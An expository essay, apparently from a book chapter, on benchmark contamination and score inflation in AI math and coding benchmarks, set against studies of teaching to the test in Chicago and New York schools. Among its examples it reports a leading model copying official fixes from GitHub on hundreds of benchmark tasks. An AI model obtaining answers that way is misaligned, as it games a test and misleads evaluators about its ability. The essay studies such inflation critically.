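### New contests in mathematics

Mathematics contests set new questions every year, and their organisers try hard not to repeat old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and compared their scores with those on the 2024 editions, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. If students at a given rank scored 60 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, a model that scored 50 percent on the 2025 contest should have scored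 about 60 percent on the 2024 contest.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this adjustment predicted. Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which is less famous and so less likely to be in training data. Balunovic and colleagues attribute the AIME gaps to contamination, a term they also apply to choosing between versions of a model by their AIME 2024 scores.

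Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 10 percentage points amounts to three problems. A few problems that happened to be harder for machines than for people could produce that gap in many models at once, but they could not explain a 40-point gap in only one model. New contests can also include problems that resemble older ones. A web search found problems similar to 8 of the 30 from AIME 2025, though most of these were easy.

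Comparisons that don't adjust for difficulty are harder to interpret. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model whose training data ended in July 2024 scored 58.5 percent on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7 percent on those from 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62 percent of the old problems and 36.7 percent of the new ones, and it answered every new problem correctly when it finished.

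The clearest sign of memorization was in the attempts that never reached a conclusion. The model still gave the right answer in 6.6 percent of these attempts on the old problems and in none on the new ones. These correct answers account for about 2.5 points of the 22-point gap. The paper attributes most of the rest to the new problems being harder or less familiar. That is plausible, but a model that has partly memorized a solution may also reach a conclusion more often.

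Tests of written proofs are just as ambiguous. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares scores on contests from before and after each model's training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on the older contests by about 14 percent of the marking scale, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 by about 6 percent. All three did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for some other contests were mixed or favored the newer problems. Memory alone should not make a model worse on old problems, so differences in difficulty must be affecting these comparisons.

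By 2026 the short-answer contests had become too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on both AIME and HMMT. The MathArena team moved on to questions drawn from new research papers. It releases a new edition of its ArXivMath benchmark almost every month, with about 50 single-answer questions, and retires each edition after three months. The models have no internet access during the test, so they can't look up the papers.

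These are the scores, in percent, of five models from the second half of 2026:

| Model | August 2026 edition | October 2026 edition | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 90.4 | 6.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 83.0 | −0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 45.7 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 5.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro fell about 15 points more than the other four models, which fell by about 4 points on average. That difference is a little under twice the standard error implied by the published margins. With five models in the table, one result like this could easily be chance.

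The August questions probably appeared after most of these models' training data was collected, so the table can show little about contamination. It mainly shows how much scores vary between two sets of new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues, drawing on a longer record, report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. This suggests that replacing the questions every month keeps contamination low.

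### SWE-bench Verified and newer bug reports

SWE-bench Verified, the most widely reported benchmark for programming, fared worse. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination.

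Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The task's hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the task description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

That percentage comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so progress may have slowed largely because few fair tasks remained unsolved.

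OpenAI looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by having GPT-5 prompt each one for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth about 6 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a Django option called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too, so it is hard to separate contamination from expertise here. Memory may also have helped with tasks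 that had no flaws, in which case the total effect would be larger than 6 points.

Models memorize a lot of public code, so a test of whether they have memorized a benchmark needs to include other code for comparison. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites research in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench's fixes far more often than matched code from outside the benchmark. Nick Heiner of Surge, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, describes a similar comparison in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026). Surge compared Claude's memory of benchmark material with its memory of other content from the same software projects, and Heiner says Claude could recite both tasks and answers from SWE-bench Verified.

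A more direct check is to test models on bug reports newer than their training data. The SWE-rebench project collects such reports and their fixes, and by June 2026 it had 860 tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The table compares scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on these newer tasks. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from Paper Notes' *SWE-rebench*, a summary of the project's 2025 paper. For the other three models, the developers reported the Verified scores, and AI-Radar, a news site, reported the newer scores, which cover 48 tasks from January 2026.

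| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 39.6 | 40.6 |

These gaps are large, but nobody matched the newer tasks to the old ones in difficulty, and developers may run their own models under more favourable conditions than those used in SWE-rebench. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both drop by about 28 points, which could be due to harder tasks, contamination that affects both models, or a combination.

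MiniMax M2.5 is a more useful comparison because it matched the other two models on the old benchmark, Verified, but scored 12 points lower on the newer tasks. This suggests that its Verified score overstated its ability more than theirs did. However, the gap is only about six of the 48 tasks, and harder tasks may simply lower a weaker model's score more.

AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* makes a similar comparison with a larger batch of tasks from January and February 2026. The top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but nearly six points apart on the newer tasks. The article takes this as a sign of how some models got their scores. But flawed tasks could have the same effect. If 16 percent of a benchmark's tasks are nearly unsolvable, good and very good models will bunch together just below 84 percent, whether or not they have memorised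 anything.

### The replacement and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks. In OpenAI's tests, contamination was rarer on this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement the same day.

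That autumn a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions after a reported flaw, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task using only the new instructions. The team kept the correction only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

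Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1 percent, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9 percent. Models this strong would have had little trouble with the discarded and repaired tasks if those had been sound, so the flaws had probably made scores understate the models' ability. A set of 51 hard tasks still separated the models, with scores from 52.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.0 percent for Opus 5.

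The repaired benchmark is still not a fresh test, because its bug reports and fixes are public and a model may have memorised some of them. Dan and colleagues did stop models from looking up answers during the test. In an earlier round of their work, a leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

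So the model could do about two thirds of these tasks without the answer, and the copying inflated its score by 114 tasks rather than 351. Likewise, counting the questions a model has seen overstates how much memorisation inflates its score, because a strong model would have got many of them right anyway.

### Private test sets and the study of 60 benchmarks

An obvious way to prevent leaks is to keep benchmark questions secret. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids, has both public and restricted sets. In December 2024 its creator, François Chollet, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8 percent on 400 public puzzles and 75.7 percent on 100 that were not public. With much more computation, it scored 91.5 and 87.5 percent. The gaps of 7 and 4 points are modest, and the organisers had not matched the two sets for difficulty.

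Balunovic and colleagues object to arrangements like OpenAI's access to FrontierMath's private problems, because they favour one developer and prevent outsiders from checking the results. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems and scores on ArXivMath across 28 models, so privileged access can't have distorted the rankings badly. One company's models could still score a few points too high, however, and the correlation wouldn't reveal inflation that affects all models equally.

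Secrecy seems to do less to keep a benchmark useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when its top scores no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks, 52 with public test data and 8 with private data. They take the difference between the best score and the fifth best, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that difference to get R, and calculate

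saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart and close to 0 when they are well separated. Take an invented benchmark with 900 questions on which the best model scores 90 percent. If the fifth-best model scores 88 percent, the index is about 0.94. If it scores 80 percent, the index is about 0.3. (The researchers calculate the uncertainty as if the test had only 30 questions, the square root of 900, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results.)

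Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which counts as high. Private and public benchmarks showed no statistically meaningful difference in saturation. Multiple-choice benchmarks saturated about as much as those with open-ended answers. In an analysis of all the features together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the best predictors of saturation.

The evidence on privacy is thin because the sample included only eight private benchmarks. If half of all private benchmarks became saturated, a sample of eight would usually contain two to six saturated ones. So the study shows that keeping test data private doesn't guarantee protection against saturation, but it can't rule out a sizeable delay. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since a test with more questions has less uncertainty and therefore a lower index for the same scores. Age had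 a weak effect when considered alone. The saturated share was 43 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Saturation also differs from inflation, because a benchmark can saturate when the best models have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as a good outcome. Keeping the questions private protects against memorised answers, but it doesn't stop models from improving, and it does little to stop developers from training them on similar questions once they know what the test is like.

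Replacing questions regularly is another defence, but its cost varies widely. An ArXivMath edition takes about $100 in computing and one day of human review, because research papers supply both questions and answers. Heiner estimates that 1,000 original programming tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours, would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of them. Surge sells this kind of work, so the estimate may be high. Still, the difference in cost helps explain why mathematics has fresh questions every month while much programming evaluation relies on old bug reports.

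### Harder questions, flawed questions and different conditions

Fresh questions can differ greatly in difficulty even when researchers produce them in the same way. Dekoninck and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and had each write 65 questions from research papers published in the same month. Gemini 4 Argon answered 76 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's questions correctly but only 52 percent of its own. Nobody had reviewed the questions, so some may have been faulty. But if a researcher had used GPT-6.1 Sol's questions as the old benchmark and Gemini 4 Argon's as the audit, the 24-point drop would have looked like severe contamination.

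The four models tested ranked in the same order on all three sets, and model rankings were similarly stable across the two versions of ImageNet. Rankings therefore seem less affected than scores by a change of questions.

Some new benchmarks are hard because their makers select questions that current models get wrong. A low score on such a set is weak evidence of whether an older score was inflated. This selection also favours faulty questions, since no model can reliably match an official answer that is wrong. The MathArena team collected contest problems that the leading models of August 2025 had failed to solve, and closer checking showed that half of the 24 candidates it had at one late stage were flawed.

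Flaws in a benchmark can also inflate a score. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) describes a 2024 audit of successful solutions on the original SWE-bench. In about a third of them, the bug report gave away the solution, and in nearly a third more, the tests were too weak to show that the fix worked. After the auditors removed these cases, the success rate fell from 12.47 to 3.97 percent. Those models were much weaker than today's, and weaker models depend more on giveaways.

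Test conditions also affect scores. On one set of mathematical programming problems, the MathArena team at first let models run code 20 times per problem. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25 to 50 percent. If a developer reports a score under generous limits and an independent tester uses strict ones, the gap between their scores may be due to the limits rather than the questions.

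### Whether gaps shrink as models improve

In mathematics, benchmark gains mostly hold up on fresh questions. The strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k, a set of new questions written to match the GSM8k benchmark, as on GSM8k itself. Models tested on MathArena's research questions usually score about the same on those from before the model's release as on later ones. One reason is that a model that can solve new problems gains little from remembering the answers to old ones.

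The gap can also shrink because scores can't exceed 100 percent. A model that scores 97 percent on this year's contest can score at most 3 points higher on last year's, however much of it the model has memorised. A shrinking gap between two nearly perfect scores is therefore very weak evidence of whether contamination has declined.

The programming results don't show the same trend. DeepSeek-V3 scored 18 points lower on newer tasks than on Verified in 2025, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 28 to 29 points lower in early 2026. The two later models did keep a larger share of their Verified scores, about 65 percent compared with 54 percent for DeepSeek-V3. But the newer tasks differed between the two years, so neither comparison establishes a trend.

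### What new questions in an old format cannot detect

Fresh questions in an old format can reveal whether a model memorised answers, but not whether it practised on similar problems, because such practice helps equally with old and new questions. If practice raised a model's score by 15 points on every AIME, the gap between its 2024 and 2026 scores would still be zero.

Dekoninck and colleagues showed on a small scale that training a model on test-like questions raises its scores on fresh ones. They used their method for writing test questions to produce almost 6,000 training questions from older papers, and had a larger model write the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, on those answers. On fresh questions from April and May 2026, its score rose by 2.8 percentage points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a test of telling true mathematical statements from false ones.

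None of the test questions were in the training data, so a check for contamination would have found nothing. The model's reasoning became much shorter after training. It may have learned some mathematics, or it may have learned what such questions usually look like and how to answer them briefly. The fresh questions can't show which of these happened, just as the parallel form of Test B in the 1991 school study could not reveal that pupils had been prepared for that kind of test.

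Models that do well on fresh questions of one kind can still fail on another kind. In early 2025, the MathArena team found that reasoning models did about as well on new short-answer contests as on old ones. But no model released before that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, scored 5 percent or more on it. On the 2026 olympiad, however, GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent.

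## Which questions the gains come from

Separate results for each kind of question can sometimes reveal practice with a test's format, which new questions in the same format cannot. Most tests follow patterns, such as covering some topics every year and others never, or always presenting a topic in the same way. If teachers prepare pupils for these patterns, scores should rise most on the questions that fit them. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) sets out this reasoning for a project that Koretz led, using data from New York, Texas and Massachusetts.

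Suppose a state test includes several questions each year about the slope of a line, and nearly all of them show the line on a graph. Over three years, pupils improve by 12 percentage points on the graph questions but by only 2 on the few that describe the line with a table of numbers. Each year, the same pupils answer both kinds on the same day, so the difference is unlikely to come from boredom or a change in who took the test, either of which might explain a gap between state test and NAEP results. But graphs may be easier to teach than tables, so the difference alone doesn't prove that anyone was teaching to the test.

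### Chicago's new policy and its two tests

In 1996-97 Chicago became the first large American city to attach heavy consequences to test results for both pupils and schools. It used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice test that the district had given for years. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who fell short in reading or mathematics had to attend six weeks of summer school, and most of those who failed again repeated the grade. Nearly half of third graders missed the standard in spring 1997, and about a fifth repeated the year.

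Schools went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Staff could lose their jobs if their school didn't improve. In the first year, 71 elementary schools were on probation.

Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed the records of individual Chicago pupils from 1993 to 2000. By 2000, scores on the Iowa test were about 0.30 SD higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in reading than predicted from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds. When Jacob compared Chicago with five other Midwestern cities that had no such policy, the effects were slightly larger, at about 0.35 and 0.25 SD. The weakest schools, which were most at risk of probation, gained the most.

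Chicago rotated several versions of the test, and some may have been easier than others. For eighth-grade mathematics in 1998, Jacob's main estimate is a gain of 0.31 SD. The estimate falls to 0.22 SD when only years with identical questions are compared, so an easier version could account for some of the gain but not most. The rise in special-education placements also kept some low scores out of the official results. But when Jacob put the excluded pupils back and assumed low scores for those who hadn't taken the test, the estimate barely changed, at 0.32 SD.

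Chicago's pupils also took a multiple-choice state test, the IGAP, which did not count towards promotion or probation under the city's policy. Chicago's IGAP scores were already rising before 1996, and in grades 3 and 6 they rose no faster afterwards. After Jacob adjusted for the earlier trend, the policy's estimated effect on IGAP scores was slightly negative in most grades and subjects.

This result depends heavily on adjusting for the earlier trend. Without the adjustment, Chicago gained between 0.05 and 0.18 SD relative to comparable Illinois districts. With it, the estimates range from −0.18 to 0.02 SD. These figures use the spread of school averages, which is narrower than the spread of pupils' scores, so they would be smaller on the scale used for the Iowa test. The Iowa gains don't depend on the adjustment in this way, since the eighth-grade mathematics estimate is still 0.26 SD without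 it.

The earlier IGAP trend may itself have been inflated. Jacob explains that before 1995 the IGAP was the test schools worried about, because newspapers compared schools' results. The state then began using it to put weak schools on a watch list. If schools had been preparing for the IGAP and then switched to the Iowa test, growth in IGAP scores could have slowed even while pupils' knowledge grew steadily. The IGAP is therefore an imperfect audit test, but its scores still show no jump to match the one on the Iowa test.

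### Mathematics gains by type of question

Chicago used the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, which let Jacob compare pupils' answers to identical questions before and after the policy. He allowed for each question's difficulty and position in the test. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, meaning computation and number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, data interpretation and word problems. A finer breakdown gives the following changes:

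| Kind of mathematics question | Change in percent correct by 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| Computation with fractions | +5.7 |
| Computation with whole numbers | +3.5 |
| Word problems with several steps | +1.2 |
| Interpreting relationships in charts and tables | +1.1 |
| Measurement | +0.7 |
| Estimation problems involving currency | −0.8 |

The individual figures are rough, with standard errors of one to two points on the differences between them, but the contrast between basic and complex skills is well established.

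The high-stakes Iowa test had many plain computation questions, while the low-stakes IGAP had fewer and put even those into sentences or word problems. So the mathematics gains were largest on the material that the Iowa test emphasised more, as we would expect if teachers had shifted time towards it. However, Jacob points out that these skills are relatively easy to teach. A good teacher who had never looked at the Iowa test might have produced a similar pattern.

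Whether this result was bad depends on what Chicago's pupils needed. Before the policy, they were about three quarters of a school year behind the national norm in mathematics, and adding fractions is a useful skill. Their scores on the complex questions also rose a little overall, so there is no sign that their problem-solving got worse as their computation improved. The score inflation comes from reading the Iowa gain as equal progress in all of mathematics.

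Chicago's policy didn't count science or social studies, but scores in those subjects rose too. In the two grades Jacob could compare, science scores rose by 0.08 SD and social studies scores by 0.05 SD over one or two years, compared with 0.23 SD in mathematics and 0.17 SD in reading. The weakest pupils gained least in science and social studies, which suggests that schools moved time away from those subjects mainly for the pupils most at risk of failing.

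### Reading gains and effort

Reading gains were similar across question types but larger towards the end of the test. By 1998, the share of correct answers had risen by 3.6 percentage points on the first fifth of the reading questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to greater stamina among pupils who used to give up towards the end but now kept concentrating. On the mathematics test, which had several short sections, the gains did not depend on a question's position.

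Greater effort raises scores without any new knowledge, so it counts as score inflation. But if pupils had been giving up early, the old scores understated what they knew. The new scores are then more accurate, though the trend overstates how much pupils learned. Faster reading would be a real improvement, but it would also help pupils most at the end of a timed test, so it can't be distinguished from stamina in Jacob's data.

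Guessing explains little of the gains. Before the policy, 38 percent of pupils left some mathematics questions blank and about 20 percent left some reading questions blank, although wrong answers carried no penalty. By 1998 the share of questions answered had risen by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, while the share of answers that were correct had risen by 4 to 5 percentage points. Even if every additional answer was a random guess, guessing would account for only 10 to 15 percent of the gains. Cheating by teachers also increased, but Jacob, citing his work with Levitt, attributes an extremely small part of the gains to it.

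### Predictable questions in state tests

Chicago bought its test from a publisher, but tests that states wrote to match their own standards were also predictable. In *The roots of score inflation*, Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) examined two states' tests for features that teachers could exploit. Their framework follows the stages at which a test becomes narrower than its subject. A state first decides which parts of mathematics to include in its standards. Test writers then test some standards often and others rarely or never. The wording of a standard can narrow the test further, and so can the way writers turn that standard into questions. For example, "understand slope" might become "find the slope of a line", and the question might then show a line that rises from left to right every year.

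Koretz, Jennings and other colleagues later used a version of this framework to study New York's mathematics tests. They sorted several years of questions by standard and laid them out in order. Some standards never came up, others always carried a lot of weight, and the same material often reappeared in the same form. New York's standards also covered substantially less than NAEP's framework or Massachusetts's standards.

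Predictable tests let teachers focus on what is likely to be tested, but they don't prove that teachers do so. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak looked for signs of this in question-level results from three states. Pupils did better on standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. Jennings and Bearak infer that teachers had aimed their lessons at these standards. This fits what teachers say in surveys, though frequently tested standards may also be the ones that deserve more teaching time anyway.

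Changes over time are more informative, because a standard's importance stays much the same from year to year. Jennings, Bearak and Koretz found that the gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils narrowed on New York's mathematics tests because black and Hispanic pupils improved on predictably tested standards. Shen found that schools improved more on questions that were easier to teach to, and that this pattern was stronger in disadvantaged schools. A shrinking gap in scores may therefore exaggerate how far the gap in knowledge has closed, as the Texas comparison with NAEP also suggested.

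### Audit questions inside the live test

In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed building an audit into the high-stakes test. A self-monitoring assessment mixes ordinary questions with audit questions that cover the same subject but avoid the usual patterns. For example, an audit question on Pythagoras' theorem could allow calculators and have an answer of 7.2, to catch pupils who had only memorised the common whole-number triangles.

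New York was a good place to try this because its scores were widely seen as inflated. Over the first three years of its testing programme, the average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. State officials publicly called the results misleading and, according to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, asked the test maker to cover more topics and make the questions less predictable from year to year.

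Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran three trials there, each with different weaknesses (*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, 2016). In the first, they put six audit questions into each version of a separate tryout test. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard because it was only a tryout. In the second, they added audit questions to the live test but could give each pupil no more than four. In the third, they used questions on standards the state was testing for the first time as the audit. This gave them more questions and very large samples, but no control over what the questions were.

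The difference between a pupil's results on ordinary and audit questions is hard to interpret, because the audit questions may just be harder. The researchers therefore looked at whether the difference was larger for pupils whom schools had more reason to coach. Imagine that pupils who passed comfortably last year now get 80 percent of the ordinary questions right and 70 percent of the audit questions. Pupils who narrowly failed last year get 65 and 48 percent. Harder questions could explain a 10-point gap in both groups, but the second group has a 17-point gap. The extra 7 points fit the attention that schools give to pupils near the pass mark. (They aren't conclusive, since harder questions might affect weaker pupils more.)

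In many of the trials' comparisons, the gap depended on whether pupils had just missed the pass mark the year before, or on how poor their school was. But several comparisons found no relationship. With so few audit questions per pupil, the trials could easily have missed a real effect, so these results are only weak evidence against the idea. Still, because the results were inconsistent, a state couldn't yet use this method to decide which schools' scores to distrust. The researchers tested only whether embedded questions could detect inflation they already knew existed, and did not try to measure how much there was.

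### Altered names, numbers and wording

Researchers can give a language model two versions of the same question without it remembering its first attempt, so they can change one feature at a time, which is much harder to do with children. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's score fell by less than one percentage point, while an early Mistral model's fell by about nine.

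These models are now outdated, and the larger drops are ambiguous even for them. Changing a name in a question doesn't change the arithmetic, so a model that then fails must have relied on the original wording. Changing 12 apples to 347 also makes the arithmetic harder, so a failure after that change could come from reliance on the original question or from the harder arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then added irrelevant details to some problems. In one, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total, although small kiwis still count. Scores fell by up to 65 percent on this set. Nearly every number in a school word problem matters, so using all of them works well on the test but badly elsewhere. Children learn this strategy too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 pupils aged about seven to nine that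 a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils worked out an answer from the numbers.

An altered problem can also require a different method. For example, a made-up problem might ask for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, which a pupil can find by squaring ten to get 100. The same shortcut gives the correct answer of 144 for the first twelve odd numbers. But it fails if the problem asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers that aren't divisible by three, which is 150.

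*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, made both kinds of change to 279 difficult competition problems. Changes that left the original method usable had little effect on the strongest models. When the change ruled out the original method, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. Some of this drop must be due to the problems being harder, but the researchers also found models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted, like someone who answers 100 to the third version above.

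*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), by Aryan Gulati and colleagues, reports a larger drop on problems of supposedly equal difficulty. They changed the variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The original questions and solutions are widely available online. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 19 models they tested, solved 41.9 percent of the original problems, and its accuracy fell by 19.6 points on the altered ones. The problems were hard enough that even the best model failed most of the originals, so memory probably helped more here than on easier benchmarks.

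### Shuffled and replaced answer options

Models can also exploit the fixed order of the options in multiple-choice benchmarks. In 2024, Norah Alzahrani and colleagues showed in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to MMLU, such as reordering the options, could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking. Shuffling leaves the content of a question unchanged, so any consistent effect comes from sensitivity to the format or from memory of the published version. The models in that study are several generations old, and today's may not be as sensitive to such changes.

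In *None of the Others* (2025), Eva Sánchez Salido, Julio Gonzalo and Guillermo Marco replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with a statement that none of the other answers was right. A model can then no longer pick the answer it recognises and has to reject every alternative. Scores on MMLU fell by an average of 57 percent, and by between 10 and 93 percent for individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest accuracy on the original questions, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy when the options changed.

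Rejecting three wrong answers is usually harder than recognising one right answer, so the 57 percent drop on MMLU may not all be due to memorisation. The same change lowered scores by 50 percent on a set of private university entrance exams, which the models were much less likely to have seen. This suggests that most of the drop on MMLU came from the harder task. The difference between the two drops is a better, though rough, guide to how much the models had relied on seeing the published questions.

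### From Python to other programming languages

OpenAI notes that the original SWE-bench took its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, Django. Most of the tasks are also small. Epoch AI reports that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish 39 percent of them in under 15 minutes and another 52 percent in under an hour. A developer preparing a model for this test would have good reason to concentrate on small repairs to Python code.

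To see how far the skill extends, the SWE-bench team released a version with 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages other than Python. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, solved 63 percent of the tasks in Verified and 43 percent of the new tasks. It kept about two thirds of its score, and nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so the drop doesn't prove that models which excel at Python benchmarks fail elsewhere, as people sometimes claim from results like this.

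Newer models did better. The scores below come from DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from the Chinese developer Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026:

| Model | Python tasks (%) | Tasks in nine other languages (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 68.0 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 8.0 |
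| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 3.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about two points apart on the Python tasks but nearly 13 points apart on tasks in other languages. Harder tasks alone don't easily explain the wider gap, since both models were tested on the same ones. GPT-5's Python score seems to have overstated its general programming ability more than Claude's did. But OpenAI reported GPT-5's Python score, while a competitor published its score on the other languages, so different test conditions may account for part of the gap.

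The gap had narrowed to 8 points by GPT-5.2. Part of the change may come from flawed tasks in the Python benchmark, which left the best models little room to improve above 80 percent while scores in the other languages could still rise. Developers had also started training for more languages. DeepSeek's training environments covered Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and several other languages, and its model had the smallest gap in the table. This is reallocation towards languages that a new benchmark had begun to measure, and it benefits people who program in them.

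Models can still favour Python when a test doesn't require it. John Yang, who created SWE-bench, later helped build ProgramBench, in which a model writes a whole program in any language and evaluators judge only whether it works. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Yang discussed how strongly models, especially GPT models, favour Python even where it looks like a handicap. According to the interview's summary, this preference is a clue to how developers trained the models after pretraining. The large amount of Python on the web may also be a cause.

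### Separating narrow preparation from added difficulty

Most tests with altered questions, like those with fresh ones, measure the drop in a model's score only once, so they don't show whether the drop has grown. If a model scores 15 points lower on altered problems than on the originals, the altered problems may always have been harder for it. But if the gap had been only 5 points for an earlier version of the same model on the same two sets, the increase would suggest that training had improved scores more on the original problems.

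A comparison group can help when there are no earlier results. The New York researchers compared pupils near the pass mark with other pupils, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared a public benchmark with private exams. Researchers could also give both versions of a benchmark to people who had prepared for neither, much as the MathArena team used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty.

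The best evidence in both fields suggests that preparation partly carries over to other questions. Chicago's pupils improved a little under half as much on complex mathematics questions as on basic ones, and GPT-5 solved more than half of the tasks in languages that the main benchmark left out. Memorised answers alone could not have produced either result.

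## Randomised trials of test incentives and coaching in schools

Chicago introduced its penalties for pupils and schools together, so Jacob could estimate only their combined effect. Audit studies have a similar weakness, because states that attach rewards to a test often change the curriculum or the test itself in the same years.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers pick 50 schools out of 100 by lot and offer bonuses only to the teachers there, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences. A new curriculum or a bad harvest affects both groups. If the bonus schools later score higher by more than chance would explain, the bonuses caused the difference. An audit test of both groups can then show how far the gain extends beyond the rewarded test.

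### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

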